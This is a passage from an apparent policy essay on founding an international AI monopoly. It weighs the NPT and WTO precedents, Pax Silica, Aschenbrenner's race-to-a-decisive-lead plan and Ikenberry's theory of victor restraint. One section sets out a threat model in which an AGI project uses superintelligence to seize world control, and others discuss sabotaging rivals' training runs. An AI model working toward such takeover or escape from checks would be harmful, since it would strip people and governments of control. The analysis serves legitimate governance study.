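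The Non-Proliferation Treaty had more unequal terms than Intelsat and attracted far more members. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it, and it opened for signature in 1968. The treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Those countries are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspections. In return, these members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers commit to negotiating towards disarmament.

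The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. France and China did not join until 1992. After 25 years, the members had to decide how long to extend it. By 1995 there were more than 170 members, and they extended it indefinitely without a vote. Some had preferred a series of shorter extensions, which would have kept pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. They settled for stronger reviews, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction.

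Unequal terms can evidently win wide acceptance when they solve a problem for the weaker side. Most countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty benefited because their neighbours gave them up too. A coalition could offer the same exchange for frontier AI. However, two Cold War rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, led the drafting of the treaty, whereas the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal would be the United States and eight of its allies.

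The indefinite extension also took away most of the weaker members' leverage. The five nuclear powers repeated their commitment to disarmament talks in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), but all five still have nuclear weapons. For countries outside an AI coalition, a promise to share control later would be worth more if the monopoly's exclusive right expired on a fixed date unless those countries voted to renew it.

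### Joining because staying out got worse

High membership does not prove that the members are better off. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued that states sometimes join institutions they wish had never existed. When a few powerful states go ahead without the others, the others can no longer keep the status quo, and they join because staying out would be worse. One of Gruber's cases is Mexico, which sought a trade agreement with the United States after Canada had already made one.

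A clearer example is the way the WTO took over from an older trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). In the negotiations that began in 1986, the United States and the European Community wanted new rules on services and intellectual property, and India, Brazil and other developing countries resisted. In an earlier round, countries could decline many of the agreements and keep their rights under GATT, but this time they had to accept or refuse the results as a single package. The United States and the European Community joined the WTO and withdrew from the old GATT, which ended their obligations to countries that belonged only to GATT. A country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. The WTO opened in January 1995, and the remaining GATT members had all joined by 1997.

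Some of the poorer countries may have gained overall, since rich countries agreed to phase out their textile quotas and poorer ones got extra time to apply the intellectual property rules. But the membership figures don't show whether they gained, because these countries would have had to join either way.

The Intelsat for AGI plan would put many countries in a similar position. Today a Brazilian company can buy advanced chips and train a large model if it has the money. Under the plan it could not buy those chips unless Brazil became a member, and Brazil would lose all AI-related trade if it defied the training limit. Nearly every country might sign, but their signatures would show little more than that they preferred membership to exclusion. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, those signatures would add little to the monopoly's legitimacy.

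A defender of the coalition could reply that the status quo is disappearing anyway. If the alternative is a race that ends in a catastrophe or in one country's dominance, outsiders might be better off under an unequal monopoly, even if they would prefer the world of 2026 to last. This reply is strong if the danger is real, but it makes the coalition's legitimacy depend on a forecast that its founders have an interest in exaggerating.

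The WTO's later history suggests that pressure at the founding need not make an institution fragile. The developing countries stayed, and the United States did the most damage, by blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear cases. An AI coalition might likewise be at greater risk from its largest shareholder than from countries that joined late and reluctantly.

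Gruber's argument is weaker for a country that can go ahead alone. China is close enough behind the United States to respond to exclusion by building its own frontier AI. The coalition could make the status quo unavailable to Brazil, but it could bring in China only by offering terms that China wanted or by gaining a much larger lead.

### Open global investment

Foreigners could also gain a share of control by buying it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI to private companies and letting people and governments around the world invest in them. He calls this "basically the status quo" and offers it as an option to compare with others, without much conviction that it is the best.

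The model allows for several competing companies or just one, and only the single-company version would be an AI monopoly. Governments could subsidise the chosen company, let it buy its competitors and restrict their access to chips. Foreign governments could hold shares too, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The host government, probably that of the United States, would regulate the company but promise not to nationalise it. Wealthy and powerful investors in many countries would then have a personal reason to defend that promise.

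This could be quicker than writing a treaty, because company law and stock markets already exist. Bostrom also argues that it would be fairer than a national project in the United States, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient for world stock ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while for control of an American project it would be about 0.96, even if all Americans shared control equally.

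Both figures show extreme inequality, and the first may understate how unequal control would be. Bostrom suggests that founders or other key parties could hold shares with a thousand votes each, which would concentrate votes far more than ownership. Shareholders who dislike what a company does can also sell, but that would not protect them from a company that ran the world's only AGI. Bostrom concedes that China might build its own AGI even if it owned part of the American company.

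Founding a monopoly through open investment would be fast and would give some foreigners a stake, but it would do little for people too poor to buy shares. Governments and charities could buy shares for them, as Bostrom suggests. A small coalition could do more by reserving equity for every country, as Forethought's plan does.

### What Pax Silica commits its members to

The United States already leads a coalition on AI, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) records that seven countries signed its declaration at the launch and that 25 had signed by August 2026. The EU signed in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Supporters of a small coalition would predict growth this fast.

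Pax Silica was easy to join, however, because its declaration demands little. In the text on the Government of Lithuania's website, the signatories "seek" ways to make supply chains more secure, "support" a trusted ecosystem of AI developers and "will endeavor" to share technology with trusted partners. Bean defends the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but reports criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Critics also object to the absence of Canada, which would be a founder of Intelsat for AGI.

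Thirty-five countries signed a separate June 2026 statement that favours growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reports that the Trump administration sees AI as a source of growth, not a technology to constrain. A monopoly would require nearly the opposite, since members would have to stop their own companies from training frontier models.

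In November ten participants went a little further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. They agreed to treat protecting supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists only five of Forethought's nine founders among the signatories: the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea.

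China still objected to Pax Silica. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the group an "exclusive small circle" and accused it of blockading the AI supply chain. The group has provoked the country a monopoly would most need to win over, without limiting anyone's development of frontier AI.

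## The case for winning a decisive lead first

A general treaty would need China's agreement, and a coalition that excluded China could lead it to build its own frontier AI. Some writers think the United States should avoid both problems by racing so far ahead that China can no longer compete, and then setting the terms of an AI monopoly itself. In 2014 Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to allow complete world domination. People who favour racing seldom use the phrase, according to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. Dario Amodei, for example, writes of "robust military superiority".

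### Aschenbrenner's national project

The best-known version of the argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a book-length series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. In one essay, *The Project*, he predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge, perhaps under defence contracts, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. As of December 2026, the companies have not merged.

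Aschenbrenner doubts there will be time to bargain first. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

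If he is right, a treaty would be unstable. When the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But a country that cheated on an AI treaty and reached superintelligence first could overpower everyone else. Governments that took AI seriously enough to sign would also understand what they could gain by breaking the treaty. Recent diplomacy gives this pessimism some support. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that expectations of a serious AI accord were low.

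*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner is too pessimistic about international cooperation and does not properly consider a pause. A pause would make cheating harder, because the cheater would have to start from existing models and run very large data centres without anyone noticing. That helps only if the pause begins before a small secret project could gain a decisive lead.

He also argues that a project with one chain of command could act faster and keep its secrets better. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because safety tests look ambiguous, while they receive intelligence that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. A council of governments might decide too late. He also thinks private companies cannot protect their models from a determined foreign intelligence service. That would take strict vetting, constant monitoring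 of staff and physical defence of the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines these needs in detail, from the chip supply chain to the project's chain of command.

The security argument is good, but it supports government protection more than it supports a monopoly. A government could guard three companies' secrets without merging the companies. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that the United States keeps its bomber and submarine designs secret even though much of the supply chain is private and open.

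A large lead could also make AI development safer. A leader only two months ahead would probably rush for fear of losing its lead. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months to check that it could control its systems, and would still be well ahead. This argument should most trouble supporters of a treaty, because a large lead lets the leader slow down without trusting anyone.

### Terms after victory

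Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and give up building superintelligence. He expects China to accept because it could no longer win. Other countries would get a similar offer, modelled partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No country could prevent the monopoly by refusing to sign.

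The offer could be generous because the leader would be secure. A country that no longer fears its rival loses little by guaranteeing that rival's independence, and superintelligence might create so much wealth that sharing some of it would be easy. Amodei has proposed a similar arrangement in which a coalition of democracies would share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support. But a secure leader would not have to offer generous terms, so the argument also depends on the claim that victors restrain themselves. The political scientist John Ikenberry has defended that claim using the history of postwar settlements.

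Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes a more moderate case, defending an American lead but not an AI monopoly. It argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by tightening controls on chip exports and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. Anthropic expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the American advantage is large. However, it denies that the race has a finish line, and it prefers a future in which a few American laboratories share the frontier.

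Anthropic and Aschenbrenner both have a financial interest in the conclusion. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, and Lawfare reported in 2024 that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. Their arguments could still be right, but their estimates of how soon a lead will become decisive deserve some suspicion.

Other writers expect a national project, or prepare for one, without urging it. Aschenbrenner himself calls his main claim "descriptive", although he plainly wants America to win. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, analyses what would happen if the American government took over AGI development, and identifies seven features that would reduce the risks. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the government to take over, but mainly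 to get a dangerous technology away from billionaires. Opponents include the R Street Institute, whose *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats such proposals as the latest case of a familiar reaction to new technology.

### How the first AGI project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a project that ends up ruling the world, though nobody founded it for that purpose. Its board controls the AGI, the AGI quickly produces superintelligence, and the board then chooses whether to hand power back. The board's control of the AGI assumes that developers can make AI systems reliably follow a set of principles. If they can, whoever interprets and amends those principles also controls any systems the AGI builds.

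The project might use superintelligence to automate more than 99 percent of the economy, raise its own army and claim the resources of space before anyone else could. Other countries would lose the ability to resist unless they acted quickly. The project could give power back by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders.

How likely such a takeover is depends on three things:

- **Speed.** If AI progress takes years to accelerate, competitors have time to catch up or intervene. If it takes weeks, they may not.
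- **Scale.** Rapid progress has to continue long enough to produce systems far beyond everyone else's. An early burst that soon runs out would leave the leader with only a modest advantage.
- **Concentration.** The project has to make most of this progress by itself. If it still needs foreign chipmaking machines, the countries that supply them can bargain.

Forethought thinks the evidence cannot rule out progress that is very fast, sustained and concentrated.

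How likely an AI project is to become a world government also depends on who runs it. A private company is the least likely to, because its own government can watch it and take it over. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war, or by withholding parts for chips until the project shared its models. A small coalition that controlled the whole chip supply chain would be harder to restrain, so it could impose its terms more easily than the United States could alone.

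AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither the United States nor China is likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony. It adds that even many optimistic researchers increasingly doubt that AI will suddenly start improving itself much faster than people can improve it. Evidence on AI research that appeared in November 2026 makes this second claim look weaker.

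Even an exclusive technology may not be decisive. The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Stopping it might have required a war that American leaders were unwilling to start. A project that could disarm its rivals without bloodshed would not face that choice. Forethought's argument therefore holds only if superintelligence makes coercion possible by means that leaders would be willing to use.

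### The American lead in late 2026

American models are months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Volz and Metz reported in September 2026 that Western experts generally put the gap at around six months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that it might grow to nine.

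Test scores give a more confusing picture. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence measured a performance gap of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October. But in the latest index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, a gap of 28 percent.

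Much of the difference comes from a change in the tests. Qi Ruifeng (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, explains in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding harder reasoning problems, real software engineering and scientific research. The same Kimi model fell from fourth in the world under the old version to twelfth under the new one. Qi thinks the new tests are closer to the work that matters. If so, the earlier figures understated the American lead.

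Three American companies share this lead. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 both score 62, only three points behind Claude. To found a monopoly, the United States would have to merge the three companies or choose one and stop the others. China's position does not depend on a single company either. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, so China could still compete if one failed.

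These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. One of them, the maker of the Firefox browser, used it to fix more security bugs in a month than it had in all of 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later studied Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models. In METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Foreign governments therefore cannot tell from public information how far ahead the leader is, and they may assume that the lead is dangerously large.

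METR's main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analysed, and 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI doing research, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration in the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

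Suppose an American company starts seven months ahead of a Chinese competitor and doubles its pace, while the competitor keeps its old pace. In a year, the American company makes 24 months' worth of progress and the competitor makes 12, so the lead grows from seven months to 19. If the American company sped up to only 1.4 times the old pace, the lead would grow to about 12 months.

METR dates the acceleration to October 2025, yet the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed between then and June 2026, according to Bloomberg Intelligence. Distillation may explain some of this, because Chinese companies can train better models on the outputs of stronger American ones. Qi expects distillation to help them less as American companies block it, while American companies use their own best models to build the next ones. Differences in chip production could also widen the gap. Anthropic cites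 an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Still, Qi thinks there is not yet enough evidence that the United States has gained a lasting advantage in research speed.

As of December 2026, nobody has a decisive lead. The usual estimates put the lead at six to nine months, which is below Anthropic's range and less than half the two years Aschenbrenner wants. China can still refuse American terms. If AI research keeps accelerating mainly in the United States, that could change within a year or two, which is too soon for most treaties.

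### Whether rivals would wait

The plan assumes that China would let the United States finish, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that it would not. If the Americans succeeded, they could dominate China, and if they lost control of their AI, everyone might suffer. Either way, China would have a reason to stop the project, and it would have to act before the project succeeded.

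A rival state could begin by spying on the project, then quietly sabotage it by having insiders or hackers spoil a model's training. If that failed, it could use computer viruses to attack the data centres' power supply or cooling systems, and finally threaten to bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each superpower holds back from seeking dominance because it expects the other to wreck the attempt.

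Secrecy would offer little protection. Belfield estimated in 2024 that by 2030 the largest training runs could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. A country could not hide a site of that size. Sabotage could erase a lead of about six months just by delaying the project for that long.

Aschenbrenner accepts much of this. He expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first, and his offer to China is partly meant to prevent a last attempt at sabotage. But he would make the offer once it was clear that the United States would win, when China would have the strongest reason to attack and might still be able to. An earlier offer would be safer, but China could then reject it or demand better terms, so the United States would still have to negotiate.

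Defenders can reply that preventive attacks on a nuclear power are rare. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. During the American atomic monopoly, the Soviet Union relied on spies and its own scientists rather than attacking American bomb factories. A Chinese leader might also hesitate to bomb American data centres over a danger that could turn out to be exaggerated. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), however, insist in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a response to critics of AI deterrence, that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into permanent dominance. They think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace if governments took steps to stabilise it.

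The reply about nuclear weapons is persuasive for missile attacks but much less so for hacking. States already break into one another's computer systems without starting wars, and a victim whose training run fails for unclear reasons has little to retaliate against. Trying to win a decisive lead would probably bring years of sabotage, with some risk of escalation. Forethought adds that countries outside the project might steal its models or take shortcuts on safety to keep up. Either would undo the main benefit of a lead.

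### Whether the leader would become a dictatorship

Aschenbrenner argues for beating China mainly because a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with robots that always obey, and use near-perfect lie detectors to find disloyal citizens. Coups and popular revolts, which have ended many dictatorships, would no longer work. But an American president could use the same tools, so his argument is also a reason to fear an American victory. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a monopoly on superintelligence could produce a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove.

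Aschenbrenner answers that the American armed forces could already seize power, but courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have prevented it. A private AI company has no comparable checks, and its chief executive might be able to overthrow the government. He also wants the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials. During the Second World War, most members of Congress knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

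This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to a chief executive, but it is weaker protection against a president, because an officer's refusal matters only while the president needs officers. Developers could train the robots to refuse illegal orders too, but whoever has final authority over the AI's principles could remove that rule. The single command and secrecy that make a national project effective would also help a few people take control before courts or legislators found out.

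By Forethought's rough estimate, moving from one ruler to a hundred million people who share control increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold. Extending control from hundreds of millions of people to all eight billion increases it only about tenfold. A defender of the national project could use this to argue that an American democracy in charge of superintelligence would secure most of the benefit of shared rule. But the project would lose nearly all of that benefit if one person took over, which is why Forethought wants several governments to have real control.

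Aschenbrenner would bring in allies too, partly as a check on how the United States used its power. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. The American secrecy law of 1946 ended most of that sharing, and in January 1948, when the United States no longer needed British help to build bombs, Britain gave up its right of consent.

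## Ikenberry's theory of how victors limit their own power

The fate of the Quebec Agreement suggests that a leader keeps its promises only while they are useful. In *After Victory*, John Ikenberry (2000) argues that leaders can have a longer-term reason to keep their promises. He says that since 1815 the winners of great wars have increasingly chosen to limit their own power, because a winner that does so can keep its advantages for longer.

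Ikenberry's argument began as a memo when he worked at the State Department in 1991 and 1992, as the Cold War ended, and a senior official asked him what had happened after other major wars. He compared the settlements of 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945. His theory is about wars, but an actor that had just gained a decisive lead in AI would face a similar choice about what to do with its new power.

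### Dominate, abandon or transform

A great war destroys the old order and leaves the winner with what Ikenberry calls a "windfall" of power. The winner can dominate the other states, using its strength to win every dispute over who gets what. It can abandon them and go home. Or it can try to turn its position into a lasting order that they support.

Weaker states fear that the winner of a war will dominate or abandon them. The winner can promise to do neither, but it is strong enough to break that promise. Ikenberry's solution is for the winner to join the weaker states in institutions, such as alliances, councils and trade agreements, that commit it to consult them and follow set procedures. He calls this strategic restraint.

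The same institutions also bind the weaker states. In return for some protection against the winner, they accept rules that the winner largely wrote. Those rules can go on favouring the winner after its advantage has shrunk. The winner also relies less on threats and bribes, because states are more willing to obey an order they accept.

Ikenberry thinks the weaker states are willing to settle early because, if they waited for the winner to decline so they could negotiate better terms, they would face its full power without protection in the meantime. The winner's motive also depends on expecting decline. Ikenberry describes it as "sitting on a declining power base" that it wants to conserve. An AI leader whose advantage kept growing might not be in that position.

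Ikenberry calls an order "constitutional" to the extent that its institutions limit the returns to power, meaning what an actor can gain from a temporary advantage. For example, a party that wins an election can pass laws, but it can't imprison the losers or cancel the next election. The losers accept the result because they know their loss is limited and may not last. Ikenberry contrasts constitutional order with a balance of power, in which only the strength of other states restrains a strong state, and with a hegemonic order, in which one state is strong enough to make the others comply. He treats constitutional order as an ideal that no postwar settlement has fully reached.

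In a constitutional AI monopoly, the host country might earn more than other members, but it could not use the monopoly's systems to disarm them or to rewrite the voting rules. Forethought proposes dividing the model weights and sharing kill switches to limit the returns to power in this way.

Ikenberry argues that institutions are "sticky", which makes it harder for the winner to tear up the rules once it has what it wanted. Governments, companies and armed forces make plans that depend on them, and each new institution makes the existing ones more useful. Exporters who have grown rich under low tariffs, for example, lobby to keep tariffs low. After a few decades, replacing the whole arrangement would hurt the leader more than keeping it.

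### The power gap and the type of state

The size of the power gap after the war is one of two variables that determine how far a winner will go in building such institutions. A winner that is far ahead can more easily give up short-term gains, and it has more to offer in exchange for the rules it wants. The weaker states also have more to fear from it, so they are keener to constrain it. Ikenberry therefore predicts that wider gaps will produce more institutions, contrary to the common expectation that very strong states ignore them.

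The other variable is whether the states are democracies. Foreign governments can follow a democracy's debates and lobby its legislature, and they get some warning when its policy is about to change. Ikenberry calls these openings "voice opportunities". A dictator can debate a policy in private and reverse it overnight. Ikenberry therefore expects institutions to bind democracies more tightly than other states.

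Applied to AI, the theory favours a coalition of democracies led by a country that is far ahead. It also gives some support to Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and offer generous terms afterwards, since a wide gap in power makes both sides more willing to bargain. A monopoly run jointly by the United States and China looks unpromising under the theory, because each would have to trust the other's promises and the United States would have little insight into how Chinese leaders make decisions.

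### The settlement of 1815

After the defeat of Napoleon, Britain was the leading power. It gave back most of the colonies it had captured from France and the Netherlands, and it agreed with Russia, Austria and Prussia to meet regularly about the peace of Europe. Roland, a historian who reviewed the book, quotes Ikenberry as calling this "a process of permanent diplomacy by conference". Earlier winners had relied on dividing and balancing power, but in 1815 the leading state tried for the first time to manage the other great powers through an institution.

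Britain also proposed a general security guarantee. Ikenberry argues that it failed mainly because undemocratic states could not make binding commitments. His best example is Tsar Alexander I of Russia, whose foreign policy was so personal and eccentric that nobody could rely on it.

However, there were limits to what Britain would accept. At the Aix-la-Chapelle conference in 1818, Alexander wanted the great powers to guarantee one another's borders and intervene against domestic unrest. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Alternative international orders*, the main objector was Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary. Britain broke with the others over intervention in Spain in 1822, and the regular congresses ended. The powers continued to consult less formally and did not fight one another until the Crimean War in 1854.

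The institutions may not be the reason the great powers stayed at peace for nearly 40 years. The settlement also divided territory in a way that gave each power a selfish reason to defend it. Many historians now think Britain and Russia dominated Europe together after 1815. If so, the period is a poor test of how a single leader behaves.

### The settlement of 1919

After the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson proposed a League of Nations, whose members would defend one another's territory against attack. RAND, an American research institute, notes that Wilson designed it as the opposite of the great-power system of 1815. The United States would have had to help defend distant countries, but it could have blocked most decisions of the League's Council, because they had to be unanimous. Wilson also promised France American help if Germany attacked.

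The Senate approved neither promise. In March 1920 it voted 49 to 35 for the peace treaty that contained the League's covenant, seven votes short of the two thirds needed, and it never voted on the promise to France. The United States never joined the League it had proposed, which was the abandonment European leaders had feared. Germany and Japan announced in 1933 that they were leaving. The League formally existed until 1946, long after it had stopped keeping the peace.

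This case is awkward for the theory, because the main Western powers were democracies and the United States had emerged from the war much stronger. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was possible. He blames its failure on Wilson's stubborn convictions, poor use of American power and missed opportunities, as well as the allies' conflicting interests. He may be right, since Wilson told his supporters to reject a version of the treaty with reservations that might have passed. But a theory is hard to disprove if its failures can be put down to bad luck or bad leaders. The vote also shows a drawback of democracy that Ikenberry plays down. A legislature's approval may make a democracy's promise more credible, but the legislature may refuse to give it.

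### The settlement of 1945

The United States was far more dominant in 1945 than it had been in 1919. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations and NATO. It also signed a security treaty with Japan and formed other alliances in Asia. It offered military protection, aid and access to its huge market. RAND reports that Franklin Roosevelt used the system of 1815, which Wilson had rejected, as a guide when designing the UN Security Council.

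In exchange, the United States accepted some limits on its conduct. It promised to convert foreign governments' dollars into gold at 35 dollars an ounce, agreed to ceilings on its tariffs and committed itself to defending Western Europe. Its allies could also influence American policy informally, through Congress, the press and the many officials who now worked with them every day.

These limits were looser than they might appear. Ikenberry admits that the United States tried to lock other states in while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". Under the NATO treaty, for example, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member decides for itself what action is necessary.

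Roland explains that the United States built two orders after the war. It dealt with its allies through shared rules and contained the Soviet Union through military and economic pressure. The theory of restraint describes only the order among allies. Glaser (2019), a political scientist, criticizes the idea of a liberal international order more generally as "inward looking" because it covers relations among members and neglects their relations with everyone else. A coalition that founded an AI monopoly could likewise treat its members with great restraint while threatening China.

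The Soviet threat also makes the case harder to interpret. Western Europe and Japan needed American protection, and the United States needed allies, so they might have cooperated without any binding institutions. Ikenberry concedes this and puts more weight on what happened after the Soviet Union collapsed. NATO expanded, members of the old trade agreement created the stronger World Trade Organization, and no major ally tried to balance American power. Many realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, had expected NATO to weaken and Germany and Japan to become rivals of the United States. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998), Ikenberry had already credited binding institutions and American restraint for the continued cooperation.

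Ikenberry thinks Western institutions also helped end the Cold War peacefully. In his account, Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because these institutions made it less likely that Germany or the United States would exploit Soviet weakness. If so, restraint among allies can sometimes reassure a rival too. But Soviet leaders also had a failing economy and few good alternatives.

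### The dispute in *International Security*

Schweller's *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001) called the book a "hugely successful first step" but rejected its central claim. In his view, an institution cannot be both independent of a strong state and able to bind it. An institution that the strong state controls can bind only weaker states, and one that it does not control has no means of making it obey. He argued that allies' trust in American intentions kept them from turning against the United States after the Cold War, and that institutions contributed little.

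The dilemma applies to an AI monopoly. Suppose the United States hosted the project and a board of member states ordered it to stop a training run. If American officials controlled the data centres and the guards, the order would work only if the United States chose to obey. If the board had its own means of enforcement, such as kill switches, it could bind the United States only while the United States could not disable them. Schweller's argument therefore does not entirely rule out binding a state through physical safeguards, which NATO and the trade agreements lacked.

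The journal *International Security* published two replies to Schweller, along with his response. In *Institutionalized Disagreement* (Jervis, Nau and Schweller), Robert Jervis agrees that an institution will not stop a major power whose leaders have decided to break the rules. But he thinks Schweller looks at the wrong moment, because by the time leaders face a decision, years of working through an institution may have changed what they want and what they can do.

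Jervis describes several ways this can happen. Officials get used to cooperating and continue out of habit. Institutions create supporters in the civil service, in interest groups and among the public. They also affect which tools a government develops. Germany has no nuclear weapons, partly because NATO gave West Germany enough security and status without them. Lower tariffs increased trade, so more people wanted still lower tariffs, which helped lead to the World Trade Organization.

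The slowest process is a change in beliefs about what is acceptable. Jervis gives an example from December 1981, when the Soviet leadership was considering whether to invade Poland. Even Mikhail Suslov, a hardline ideologist, argued that after so much public work for peace it was "impossible for us to change our position". Still, Jervis finds Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry about the United States, whose power and insularity let it resist much of this influence. He thinks the effect is larger among European states.

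Habits of cooperation can also fade. Changing Global Orders' *On Learning, Progress and Global Order* argues that by July 1914 European leaders had "unlearned" how to stop a crisis from becoming a general war and had lost the tools and attitudes that made the system of 1815 work. Jervis's mechanisms would need continual practice to protect an AI monopoly. They would also need time, like the habits of obedience that Young described.

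Henry Nau objects instead that institutions are more a result than a cause, because by Ikenberry's own account the power gap and the type of state determine whether a constitutional order appears. Nau thinks the real cause is shared political identity, meaning similar beliefs about when a government may legitimately use force. In his view, Western democracies don't feel threatened by American military power because Americans accept much the same limits on force as they do.

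Nau supports this by arguing that the number of institutions does not determine the kind of order. The Soviet Union built many institutions with its Eastern European allies in the Warsaw Pact, but the allies did not regard the order as legitimate, and it collapsed when the Soviet Union did. The Group of Seven, a forum of leading democracies, has far less formal structure than the UN, yet Nau considers relations among its members a real constitutional order. For an AI monopoly, this would make the choice of members more important than the details of the charter. It would also leave the monopoly vulnerable to political change, since according to Nau, "all bets are off" if identities shift.

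Schweller replies that identity explains too little, because the United States remained a liberal democracy while its policies changed. It avoided foreign alliances before the Second World War and joined them afterwards, and it protected its industries before 1934 but later promoted free trade. He also doubts that the United States restrained itself after the Cold War, since it enlarged NATO and sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans. He mentioned that it might soon fight in Iraq again. It invaded in March 2003 after failing to win the Security Council's approval, which fits his view that institutions do little to restrain a state at the moment of decision.

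### A test of whether institutions matter

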